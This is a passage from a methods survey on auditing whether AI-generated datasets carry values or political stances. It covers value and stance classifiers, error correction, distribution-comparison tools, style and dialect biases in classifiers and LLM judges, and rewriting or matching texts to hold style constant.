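A dataset can express more than political stances. In *Value Imprint*, an earlier audit, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) used a broader list of values. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value", selected 120 articles, and sorted the values discussed in them into seven groups. The groups cover values such as information seeking, wisdom, well-being, justice, and the rights of people and animals.

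Five researchers applied this list to 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. On the 200 texts that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. They then trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to predict the labels. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.63 for empathy and helpfulness to 0.88 for justice and rights. People checked 500 of its labels and judged 84% correct.

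The classifier labelled three full datasets: HH-RLHF, WebGPT (answers to general questions) and GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common value in all three, making up 67% of the GPT-4 data and 78% of WebGPT. Justice and rights was the rarest, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of the GPT-4 data and 0.04% of WebGPT. Obi and colleagues concluded that the datasets favour useful information over social and civic values, and warned that models trained on them may handle ethical questions poorly.

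The examples suggest that the labels mainly describe what the user asked about. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel is labeled wisdom and knowledge. When a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant only asks if they are sure, the exchange is labeled justice and rights. Another user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests redefining the word "woman". The annotators labeled this exchange civility and tolerance, though they noted that the answer was unethical.

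The chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF have almost identical value profiles. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of answer hardly differ in stance, but the method could easily have missed a difference. The classifier accepted at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the two versions of a conversation in this dataset usually differ only in the final answer, which may have been cut off in long conversations.

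### Value labels and stance labels

Stance labels distinguish support from opposition, so they can show whether a dataset is balanced or leans one way, but most value labels have no opposite. An answer that defends animal rights and one that dismisses them could both be labelled "justice and rights". A dataset with equal numbers of each would then have the same value profile as one in which every answer defends animal rights.

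Stance labels cover only the issues on the list, and they don't separate texts that support more work visas to fill jobs from texts that support them out of fairness. Value labels can, and they also apply to texts that take no side on any issue.

The rules for assigning labels also affect the results. Obi and colleagues gave each text exactly one value, so the values' shares always add up to 100%. If a generator wrote more explanations of science, the share for justice would fall even if it wrote just as many texts about rights as before. Ceron and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling each policy separately.

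It seems best to use both value labels and stance labels to detect value leakage. A value label can show which considerations a generator raises, and a stance label can show which side it takes. Both should describe the answer rather than the question, because the generator may not have chosen the question.

### Correcting a share for classifier errors

Even a good classifier can give a misleading share, especially for something rare. Two error rates are needed to correct it. Sensitivity is another name for recall: the probability that the classifier labels a text positive if it really is. Specificity is the probability that it labels a text negative if it really is. The observed share of positive labels is then

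observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

The first term counts the real positives that the classifier finds, and the second counts the negatives that it mislabels. Solving for the true share gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that a classifier labels 12% of answers as favouring stricter limits on immigration, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true share is

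(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%.

In 1,000 answers, about 93 favour stricter limits, and the classifier correctly labels 75 of them. It also wrongly labels 45 of the other 907 as favouring stricter limits, which makes 120 positive labels in total. More than a third of its positive labels are therefore wrong, even though it correctly labels 95% of the negatives.

The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 6.8% at a specificity of 0.93 and zero at 0.88. Researchers have to estimate specificity from human labels, so the size of the human-labelled set matters. With 2,000 classified answers, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 7.4% to 11.2%. If the error rates are estimated from 100 positive and 300 negative human-labelled answers, the interval widens to about 5.7% to 13.0%. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the human-labelled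 set, and classifying more answers would not remove it.

The error rates must also come from texts like those in the dataset. The precision and recall that Ceron and colleagues report for left-leaning news articles imply a specificity of about 0.92. The ensemble labelled 3.84% of documents in Dolma 3 left-leaning, and with the error rates from news articles, the formula gives a true share of about −8%, which is impossible. This is probably because neutral news articles about politics are easy to mistake for partisan ones, while most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Correcting the share for Dolma 3 would require human labels for a random sample of its documents.

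For a classifier with three labels, such as support, neutral and oppose, the correction uses a matrix C. Each column of C gives the probabilities that a text of one true class receives each label. The corrected shares are C⁻¹ multiplied by the observed shares. Both versions of the correction assume that error rates are the same for every text in the dataset, which is false if error rates depend on writing style.

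### Comparing two datasets without a fixed list

A fixed list reveals only the kinds of leakage that somebody thought to look for. Other methods compare two collections of text and propose differences in plain language. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presented an early version, in which GPT-3 suggests differences after reading a few samples and another model checks each suggestion on a larger set. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added a stated goal for the search, so a user can ask for a particular kind of difference. Its method generates 60 suggestions and discards any with a p-value above 0.001.

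*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o reads a few pairs at a time and proposes scales on which the answers differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judge which answer in each new pair is higher on the scale. Each judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges hardly agree or if it barely separates the models that wrote the answers. It then looks for new scales in the pairs that the existing scales fail to distinguish.

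With ten such scales, a simple classifier identified the source of an answer 80% of the time in conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The best source classifiers are much more accurate, but the scales show which differences this one used. Llama-3-70B used more bold type and humour than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and was more willing to give controversial answers. GPT-4 and Claude commented more on ethics and on their own limitations.

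Sparse autoencoders are another way to generate proposals. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes a long list of numbers using a few features from a fixed set. The features often correspond to something recognizable, such as slang or safety warnings. Nick and Lily, two researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and extracted features from its internal activity. They looked for features that were more common in one model's answers than in another's. The method only requires running the finished texts through Llama, so the texts can come from any model.

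They found that Grok-4 was more likely than other leading models of the time to point out ambiguities in a question, that GPT-OSS-120B used tables heavily, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro often opened with phrases like "Of course!". In one comparison, the method used 700,000 tokens, while having a language model read every pair used 3.3 million. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a later conference paper on the approach, also reports that the method is more reliable than using language models alone.

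*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on preference data, using the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. GPT-5 then described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model condense preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

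Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment also shows how much the differences between answers depend on the way developers generate them. Contributors to both datasets were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. For Community Alignment, developers asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment.

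### Testing the proposals on new text

A language model that reads 20 pairs of answers will nearly always find a difference to describe, whether or not it exists in the rest of the data. Any difference it proposes therefore needs testing on texts outside those pairs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this test for comparing a model before and after a change. It would work equally well for comparing two generators.

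Both models answer the same prompts, which are grouped by subject. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes one difference between the two models. This difference is then tested on other prompts from the same group. All answers to a given prompt are used either for proposing the difference or for testing it, since near-copies in both sets would make the test too easy. In the test, a second language model receives the proposed difference and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.

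If the proposed description is right, answers from one model should tend to score higher than answers from the other. The Mann–Whitney test checks this by comparing every answer from one model with every answer from the other. The AUC is the share of comparisons that go the expected way, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the description doesn't distinguish the models at all and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

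Testing many proposals will produce some false positives by chance. With m proposals, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. Keeping the first k proposals limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by instructing a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, then comparing it with the original. In every run, at least one surviving proposal described the right persona, even though the prompts concerned other subjects. These proposals had an average AUC of 0.96. But about a third of the groups did not yield a correct description, and the proposals that did not describe the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90. So a description can pass the test because it is related to the real difference, even if it doesn't identify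 that difference correctly.

The same paper criticizes VibeCheck for not controlling the context of the answers and for weak statistics. The first criticism seems overstated, because VibeCheck compares answers to the same prompts. The second criticism is fairer. VibeCheck scores each pair as −1, 0 or 1 and keeps a scale if the average is at least 0.05. With 400 pairs and no ties, chance alone would often produce an average that large.

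To test a description, Movva and colleagues instead have a language model read up to 300 new pairs and mark which answer in each pair fits the description better. They then check whether its marks correlate with the strength of the feature. They use a strict threshold because they test many features, but with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Some descriptions may therefore capture only a small part of what a feature responds to, and the researchers advise reading examples before relying on a description.

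### Sorting the differences into style and values

Like source attribution, these tests do not distinguish style from values. Someone still has to check each difference against the working test for style and the definition of a value.

| Difference found | Source | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Movva and colleagues | Style |
| Openings like "Of course!" | Nick and Lily | Style |
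| Emphasis on sustainable options | Movva and colleagues | Value |
| Definite opinions instead of neutrality | Movva and colleagues | Stance, if the opinions lean one way |
| More comments on ethics | Dunlap and colleagues | Either: a stock disclaimer or a real consideration |
| Refusal of the request | Movva and colleagues | Either: depends on which requests |

A feature's description does not always show what the feature responds to. When Nick and Lily tested their method on texts with an "organized" tone, one of the three strongest features was described as responding to Qt, a software framework, and other technology terms beginning with Q. Another was described as responding to formal questions in question-and-answer formats, so the first may have been responding to the letter Q used to label questions. If so, anyone sorting features by description alone would have mistaken a difference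 in layout for one in subject matter.

The reason for a difference can also be easy to mistake. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. Opposition to environmental protection would also be a surprising explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The emphasis is still a value in the answers, but the annotators' dislike of it is weak evidence about their own values.

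If a difference does look like a value, the developer can add it to the fixed list and count how often it appears. For sustainability, the developer could give two generators the same travel questions, none of which mentions the environment, and have people label a few hundred of the answers. Comparing those labels with the classifier's would give its error rates, which the developer could use to estimate how often each generator raises sustainability unprompted.

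## When a value classifier responds to style

The correction for classifier errors fails if error rates depend on writing style. If a classifier produces more false positives on one generator's wording than on another's, it will show a difference in values between two datasets that express the same values.

### A gap made by style alone

Suppose generators A and B each write 1,000 answers, and 50 answers from each favour stricter limits on immigration. A classifier finds 80% of these answers from each generator. On the other 950 answers, its specificity is 0.98 for A but 0.94 for B. Perhaps B often uses words such as "strict" and "control", even in advice about office passwords, and the classifier sometimes mistakes them for a position on immigration.

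| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that favour stricter limits | 50 | 50 |
| Correct positive labels | 40 | 40 |
| Other answers | 950 | 950 |
| False positive labels | 19 | 57 |
| Measured share | 5.9% | 9.7% |

Generator B appears to favour stricter limits over 1.6 times as often as generator A, although the true share is 5% for both. When two generators have the same true share p and the classifier is equally sensitive to both, the false gap is (1 − p) times the difference in specificity. Here that is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8 percentage points. The gap is widest when neither generator expresses the value at all, so this error affects rare values most.

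Classifying more answers only makes the false result look more certain. The gap is about 3.2 standard errors with 1,000 answers from each generator, and about 10 with 10,000. Correcting both shares with the same error rates can also widen the gap. If an auditor pools the human-labelled answers from A and B and estimates a single specificity of 0.96, the corrected shares are 2.5% and 7.5%, which increases the gap to 5 points. Both shares return to 5% only when each is corrected with its own generator's specificity, 0.98 for A and 0.94 for B.

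Style can also hide a real difference. If 9.9% of A's answers favoured stricter limits and 5% of B's still did, the classifier would give a rate of 9.7% for both.

### Dialect and complexity

Researchers first documented this kind of error in classifiers that detect offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on several widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data. Both studies compared different tweets, so the content may have differed along with the dialect.

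Later work controlled more closely for content. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied 17 reward models, which score answers for use in preference training. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect they call African American Language. The models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

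All 17 models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, the results were mixed: six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the dialect, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of the dialect had given earlier output from the same software a middling 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been reacting partly to odd sentences. (The human-written texts also had no prompts, which makes the two tests harder to compare.)

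Dialect seems to affect stance labels less than language complexity does. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, asked five language models whether social media and debate posts were for or against a target, such as a politician or the legalization of marijuana. They balanced the samples so that each writing style had the same mix of true stances, then measured how much a model's chance of recognizing a stance varied between styles. The average gap was 4 to 9 percentage points for dialect and 7 to 20 for complexity, depending on the model.

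Some of the largest gaps were on marijuana, where most of the models were less likely to recognize opposition in simple language than in complex language, by up to 40 points for Mistral 7B. Style may not explain the whole gap, because real posts in simple and complex language may also differ in how clearly they argue. Still, an auditor who compares a terse generator with an elaborate one should expect some of this gap. The five models are small or old by now, and newer ones may do better.

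Evidence from current systems suggests that the problem persists. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems for detecting harmful text, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, in eleven languages. Some test cases were pairs that share a slur or swear word but use it differently, such as an insult and an expression of solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful cases from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

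### Tone and topic in place of stance

A text's tone is a poor guide to its stance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. Stance also depends on the target, since an answer that supports more work visas also opposes stricter limits.

A classifier can score well without being given the target. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, trained one classifier on tweets about company mergers without specifying which merger each label referred to. Its average F1 score was 0.720, the same as that of a classifier given the merger and close to the human score of 0.736. Words like "approves" and "blocks" often indicated the label, and only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one merger.

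The researchers then added a reversed version of each merger as a new target, so a tweet supporting the merger counted as opposing its reverse. They also paired tweets with unrelated mergers. On the new dataset, the score of the classifier that saw only the tweet fell to 0.26, barely above the 0.22 expected from guessing. The score of the classifier that also saw the target fell to 0.51, so it too had relied heavily on the tweet's wording.

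Language models make similar mistakes without any training on such data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label positive-sounding texts as support and negative-sounding ones as opposition. Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading cue raised the paper's measure of bias in four of six tests and lowered it in two. That measure is imperfect, because it also rises when a model favours one label regardless of sentiment, but the results give no reason to think the instruction works.

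*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) estimated how much an article's sentiment affects whether it is labelled left, centre or right. Experts at AllSides, a site that rates media bias, had labelled 9,830 news articles, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 labelled the same articles. Among 1,424 of them, going from fairly negative to fairly positive sentiment about Donald Trump moved the experts' labels to the right by an estimated 0.14 of a category, though the interval for this estimate just includes zero. The shift was 0.26 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for Llama 3.3. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini's shift fell to 0.16.

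Praise for Trump is evidence about an article's politics, so some effect is reasonable, but the models gave it too much weight, about twice as much as the experts did. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores for the whole study, which may have inflated its own figure but would not explain the result for GPT-4o mini. A generator that is upbeat about everything could therefore appear to support whatever policies its prompts mention.

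### Judges that favour their own family

Many value classifiers are language models, often called judges, that follow a written instruction. If a judge comes from the same family as one of the generators, it may treat that generator's texts differently.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. Bias was measured as how much better a family's answers did with their own family's judge than with the other three. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the others. All four families had an advantage with their own judge, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

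Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is a more obvious method, but it would have given the wrong answer because it ignores answer quality. It makes Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. After adjusting for quality, each of these two families has a 7.6-point advantage with its own judge.

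The advantage may come largely from familiar wording. On average, judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text. Adding this familiarity to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association, since a judge could also find good answers easier to predict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with reference scores for the same answers, and also found that style influenced self-preference.

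In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. These studies asked judges to compare or rate answers, so they do not show how large this family bias would be for a label such as "favours stricter limits". The bias is probably a bigger risk for labels that involve approval, such as "fair" or "balanced".

A similar effect can occur in detection. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) introduced a test of harmful prompts, 380 of which came from a Mistral model. A small classifier from Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, well above the other classifiers. After another model paraphrased the 380 prompts, the Mistral classifier's score fell to 94%, while the others' scores barely changed. The Mistral classifier had probably recognized something in the related model's writing, although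 the researchers did not test for this directly.

### Values without marker words

Classifiers also miss values that a text expresses indirectly. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) rated how much inference each of 2,709 texts required, based on factors such as whether it named the target or relied on irony. Among texts with a real stance, GPT-4o mini correctly labelled 75.5% of the most direct, 60.5% of the middle group and only 32.3% of the most indirect. In one of the two datasets, it labelled 68 of the 87 most indirect opposing texts as having no stance. None of the 13 usable alternatives to a plain prompt, including debate between models and Wikipedia searches, improved accuracy on that dataset's hardest texts.

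A value classifier that responds to style can also create a false difference between generators. Suppose generators A and B each take a side in 20% of their answers, A bluntly and B by implication. If the classifier detects 75.5% of these answers from A and 32.3% from B, with no false positives, the measured shares are 15.1% and 6.5%. B would look more neutral because it is less direct.

Classifiers may also label too many texts "neutral" when the subject is sensitive. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models label 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. The models labeled only 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% as opposed. Adding an instruction about safety and fairness lowered the share further for two of the three. All three models are small, and Kotte does not claim that the pattern extends to other political topics.

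A stance classifier may miss one-sided selection of facts, as in an answer on work visas that mentions only rents and wages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses a five-point scale that would catch it, because it rates whether a text presents only the positive aspects of a subject, only the negative ones, or some mixture. But the scale would give the same grade to equally negative answers about rents and about crime.

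To detect omissions, an auditor can list the considerations relevant to a question and count how often each generator mentions them. The answers should be about the same length. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a difference in length for a difference in priorities.

### Five checks for an auditor

The first check uses **texts with a known stance in each generator's style**. The auditor asks each generator to write answers that support a policy, oppose it or take no side, much as Bhatia and colleagues did for their opposed pairs, and has people confirm that the answers follow the request. The classifier's error rates on these answers show whether it handles both styles equally well. If it does, style is unlikely to explain a gap between similarly explicit answers. But a model told to oppose a policy will probably oppose it plainly, so the test provides little evidence about how the classifier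 handles positions expressed through hints or omissions. The answers without a stance also need to cover ordinary subjects like office passwords, because most false positives in a real dataset would come from such subjects.

**Restyling the same text** gives more direct evidence of cause. The auditor has B's answers rewritten in A's style with their positions intact, then counts how many labels change in each direction. In the example at the start of this section, false positives among B's 950 other answers should fall from 57 to about 19. If the labels stay the same, the features that the rewrite changed did not cause the gap. But other features of B's style may have survived, and a rewriter can alter a text's values as well as its wording. The rewritten text may also be unnatural, as it perhaps was in Mire and colleagues' experiment.

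An auditor can test whether a classifier responds to stance by **reversing the stance and keeping the style fixed**. Li and colleagues had a language model make whatever changes were needed to turn a supporting text into an opposing one, or the reverse. Kaushal and colleagues' reversed targets take less work, since the text stays the same and only the question changes, for example from "more work visas" to "fewer work visas". A classifier that relies only on tone or topic will give the same label both times. But even a classifier that gets every reversal right could still make the error in the worked example and find positions in texts that have none.

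**Judges from several model families** can show whether a result depends on who does the labelling. Each judge should label the texts of every generator. Some judges apply a label more freely than others, so the family effect for judge j and generator g is

effect = share(j, g) − mean for judge j − mean for generator g + overall mean.

Suppose the judge from family A detects a value in 6% of A's answers and 10% of B's, while the judge from family B detects it in 9% and 13%. The second judge detects the value more often, but the gap is 4 points for both. The family effect is therefore zero, and bias towards their own families does not explain the gap. Both judges could still misread B's style in the same way, just as all of Kotte's models underestimated opposition to abortion. Averaging several judges does not guarantee agreement with people either. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political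 Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three judges had a correlation of 0.626 with human ratings of political lean on 100 answers, which accounts for about 39% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers deliberately chose these answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least.

The last check is to **have people label a random sample of each generator's texts from the dataset**, without telling them which generator wrote each text. This covers the texts that matter, including indirect ones, and gives each generator its own error rates for the correction. It also takes a lot of labelling. With 100 negative texts from each generator, the difference between specificities of 0.98 and 0.94 is less than 1.5 standard errors, so the auditor could easily miss it. With 300 from each, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate when a value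 is rare. If 5% of texts express the value, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 positives.

The auditor should compare the labels text by text, because totals can match by coincidence. One of Kotte's models correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, but it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out. With the same error rates on a dataset where 10% of tweets were hateful, it would have reported about 28%.

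Human labels avoid the classifier's errors, but labellers also react to style. Annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap et al. made them aware that it was in African American English. People who find chatty answers insincere, or formal ones cold, may likewise read positions into them, and hiding the generator's name would not prevent that.

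## Rewriting and matching texts to hold style constant

An auditor who finds a gap between two generators' value profiles needs to know how much of it would remain if both wrote in the same style. The auditor can have a model rewrite both datasets, compare only texts that already share a style, or measure style with a model trained to ignore content. Each method removes some style but can also remove some values.

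### Rewriting both datasets

The auditor gives the unlabeled answers from both generators to a rewriter, preferably a model unrelated to either, with one instruction, such as to rephrase each answer in plain prose and keep every position. The auditor then runs the same value classifier on the rewrites and compares the gap between the generators with the gap before rewriting. Summaries remove more style than paraphrases. In Sun and colleagues' study, the generators were still easy to recognize after paraphrasing.

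Comparing a rewrite with an original is risky, because the rewriter may change more than it should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with a reward model that scored film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then tested whether the opening vowel affected the score, which it shouldn't. When GPT-4o rewrote the openings, it also corrected the typos, although it was told to change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so the opening vowel seemed to have lowered it.

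The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, since neither rewrite had typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave an average effect near zero, however many typos the researchers had added.

The restyling check for classifiers has the same weakness if the auditor compares B's original answers with versions rewritten in A's style. It is better to rewrite those versions back into B's style and compare the A-style rewrites with the B-style ones. This works if the rewriter has the same side effects in both directions and they change the score equally in either style. A rewriter that softened opinions only when making a text more formal would still bias the result.

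### Matching and regression

Matching avoids rewriting. The auditor tries to pair each of A's answers with one of B's to the same prompt that has the same format and tone and nearly the same length, and drops any answer without a partner. An auditor who controls the generation can make the answers more alike in advance, for example by limiting stock phrases. Regression instead keeps every answer and estimates how much each style feature changes the chance of a label.

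Suppose two generators each write 1,000 answers about work visas, and a classifier labels those that favour more visas.

| | Chatty answers | Terse answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator A** | 240 of 800 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 27% |
| **Generator B** | 50 of 200 (25%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 13% |

The raw gap is 14 percentage points, but among answers of the same style it is only 5. A linear regression gives

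share labelled = 0.10 + 0.05 × A + 0.15 × chatty,

where A is 1 for generator A and 0 for B, and "chatty" is 1 for chatty answers and 0 for terse ones. Generator A is chatty 60 points more often, so style accounts for 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 of the gap. The other 0.05 is the adjusted gap. Matching would give the same 5 points on average, from 200 chatty pairs and 200 terse ones, but would discard 600 answers from each generator.

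The adjusted gap is also less certain, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 to 17.5 for the raw gap.

The coefficient of 0.15 may arise because the classifier scores cheerfulness as support, in which case the adjustment is right. But if chatty answers do favour more visas, the adjustment has removed a real difference between the datasets.

### Style embeddings

A label such as "chatty" leaves out most of a text's style. A style embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, designed so that texts in the same style get similar numbers whatever their subject. Researchers trained earlier embeddings on social media posts, treating posts by the same author as examples of the same style. But authors often return to the same subjects, so these embeddings also captured content.

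Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, had GPT-4 write the training examples instead. For each of 40 style features, such as the active voice, it wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same content, one with the feature and one without it. The researchers then built triples from these sentences: an anchor *a*, a sentence *p* in the same style on another topic, and a sentence *n* in a different style. In half of the triples, *n* was a paraphrase of the anchor. Training minimizes

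max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1),

where f(x) is the embedding of x. This loss reaches zero only when the anchor is closer to the sentence that shares its style than to the other one, by a margin of 0.1 in squared distance. Placing paraphrases close together therefore makes the loss worse. An auditor can use the finished embedding to match each of A's texts with the nearest of B's, or add its numbers to a regression.

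Style embeddings still encode a lot of content. One test asks whether an embedding places a text closer to one with the same style or to one with the same content. StyleDistance placed it closer to the same-style text 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the best earlier style embedding and 5% for an ordinary language model. It did much better on formality (72%) than on contractions (20%). *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes the danger of adjusting for a representation that encodes the feature under study. If an embedding partly records whether a text favours more visas, adjusting for it will hide some of the difference the auditor wants to measure.

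The choice of style features to match also matters. StyleDistance's 40 features include positive sentiment, politeness, certainty and sarcasm, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some features blur the line between style and content. An auditor who matches texts on certainty treats the difference between "we must issue more visas" and "we might issue more visas" as style.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the data to learn what to adjust for. They have an open model write a text, or repeat an existing one word for word, and record the model's internal numbers for it. A small neural network condenses these numbers into a shorter list that helps predict readers' responses beyond what the feature of interest explains. They adjust only for this shorter list, because the full set of numbers already determines whether the text has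 the feature. In simulations, their estimates were less biased than those from methods that use existing embeddings. They designed the method for survey experiments, so an auditor would need to adapt it.

### When the remaining gap is a difference in values

Rewriting, matching and embeddings all aim to compare positions with style held constant. Political scientists have worked out the assumptions behind this kind of comparison, because they often study how one feature of a text affects its readers. In one experiment, Fong and Grimmer had 1,886 voters rate politicians' biographies. The biographies that mentioned military service could also differ from the others in length, education and family details, so a simple comparison of ratings would mix the effect of military service with the effects of these other differences.

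Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that turns a text into a category, such as "mentions military service", a codebook function. Their analysis relies on an assumption from Fong and Grimmer, called sufficiency, that texts with the same codes get the same response on average. If two biographies mention military service but only one mentions a dishonourable discharge, the code misses a difference that could change the response. In an audit, two answers with the same positions and the same coded style should be equally likely to receive a given label, whichever generator wrote them. Otherwise, the remaining gap between generators may still partly reflect style.

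Imai and Nakamura add an assumption called separability, which requires that the feature of interest could change while the features held constant stay the same. For example, removing "Great question!" from an answer about visas doesn't change the answer's position, but removing all its hedges may. Having a language model write or edit the texts does not guarantee separability, because, as Imai and Nakamura point out, a model told to change one concept may also change others that usually accompany it.

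Both generators must also produce texts in each style the auditor compares, a condition known as overlap. If A were always chatty and B always terse, no answers would be comparable. To check for overlap, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the generator from the style features alone. If its predicted probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, few texts have a counterpart from the other generator. Classifiers can identify a text's generator so accurately that an auditor who adjusts for very detailed style features may have almost nothing left to compare.

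Finally, the auditor should choose the values and style features before seeing the result. Someone who keeps adding features until a gap disappears will eventually succeed by chance. Egami and colleagues recommend developing the codebook on one random part of the data and estimating the effect once on the rest.

### Too little correction and too much

Suppose the visa auditor has adjusted for chattiness but not for optimism. If an upbeat tone raises the chance of a "favours more visas" label by 20 percentage points whatever the answer's position, and A's answers are upbeat 25 percentage points more often than B's among both chatty and terse answers, optimism alone produces a gap of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. That would account for the entire adjusted gap, and the generators' values might not differ.

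Adjusting for hedging can cause the opposite error. Suppose 60% of A's answers and 40% of B's favour more visas, and the classifier makes no mistakes. Both generators hedge 10% of the answers that favour more visas and 90% of the others. Among hedged answers, A's share in favour is 0.06 / 0.42, or 14.3%, and B's is 0.04 / 0.58, or 6.9%, a gap of 7.4 points. The gap is the same among unhedged answers. Comparing only answers with the same amount of hedging reduces a real difference of 20 points to about 7, because hedging was partly how the generators expressed their positions.

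Rewriting a single text to change its style can also change what it conveys. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote a news item to lower its emotional intensity and suit a conservative style, with instructions to preserve its facts and core viewpoints. The rewrite replaced an accusation about discrimination with statements about how a policy was "viewed" and what it "could permit". Even expanding a contraction may matter. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which examines rewritten personal stories, argues that "I cannot stop crying" is less immediate than "I can't stop crying".

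No statistical test can determine whether a hedge is style or part of a position. It seems best to adjust first for features that clearly pass the working test for style, such as headings and greetings, then add hedging, certainty and emphasis in a second adjustment. If the gap changes only after the second adjustment, someone should read the texts.

### How rewriting changes values and stances

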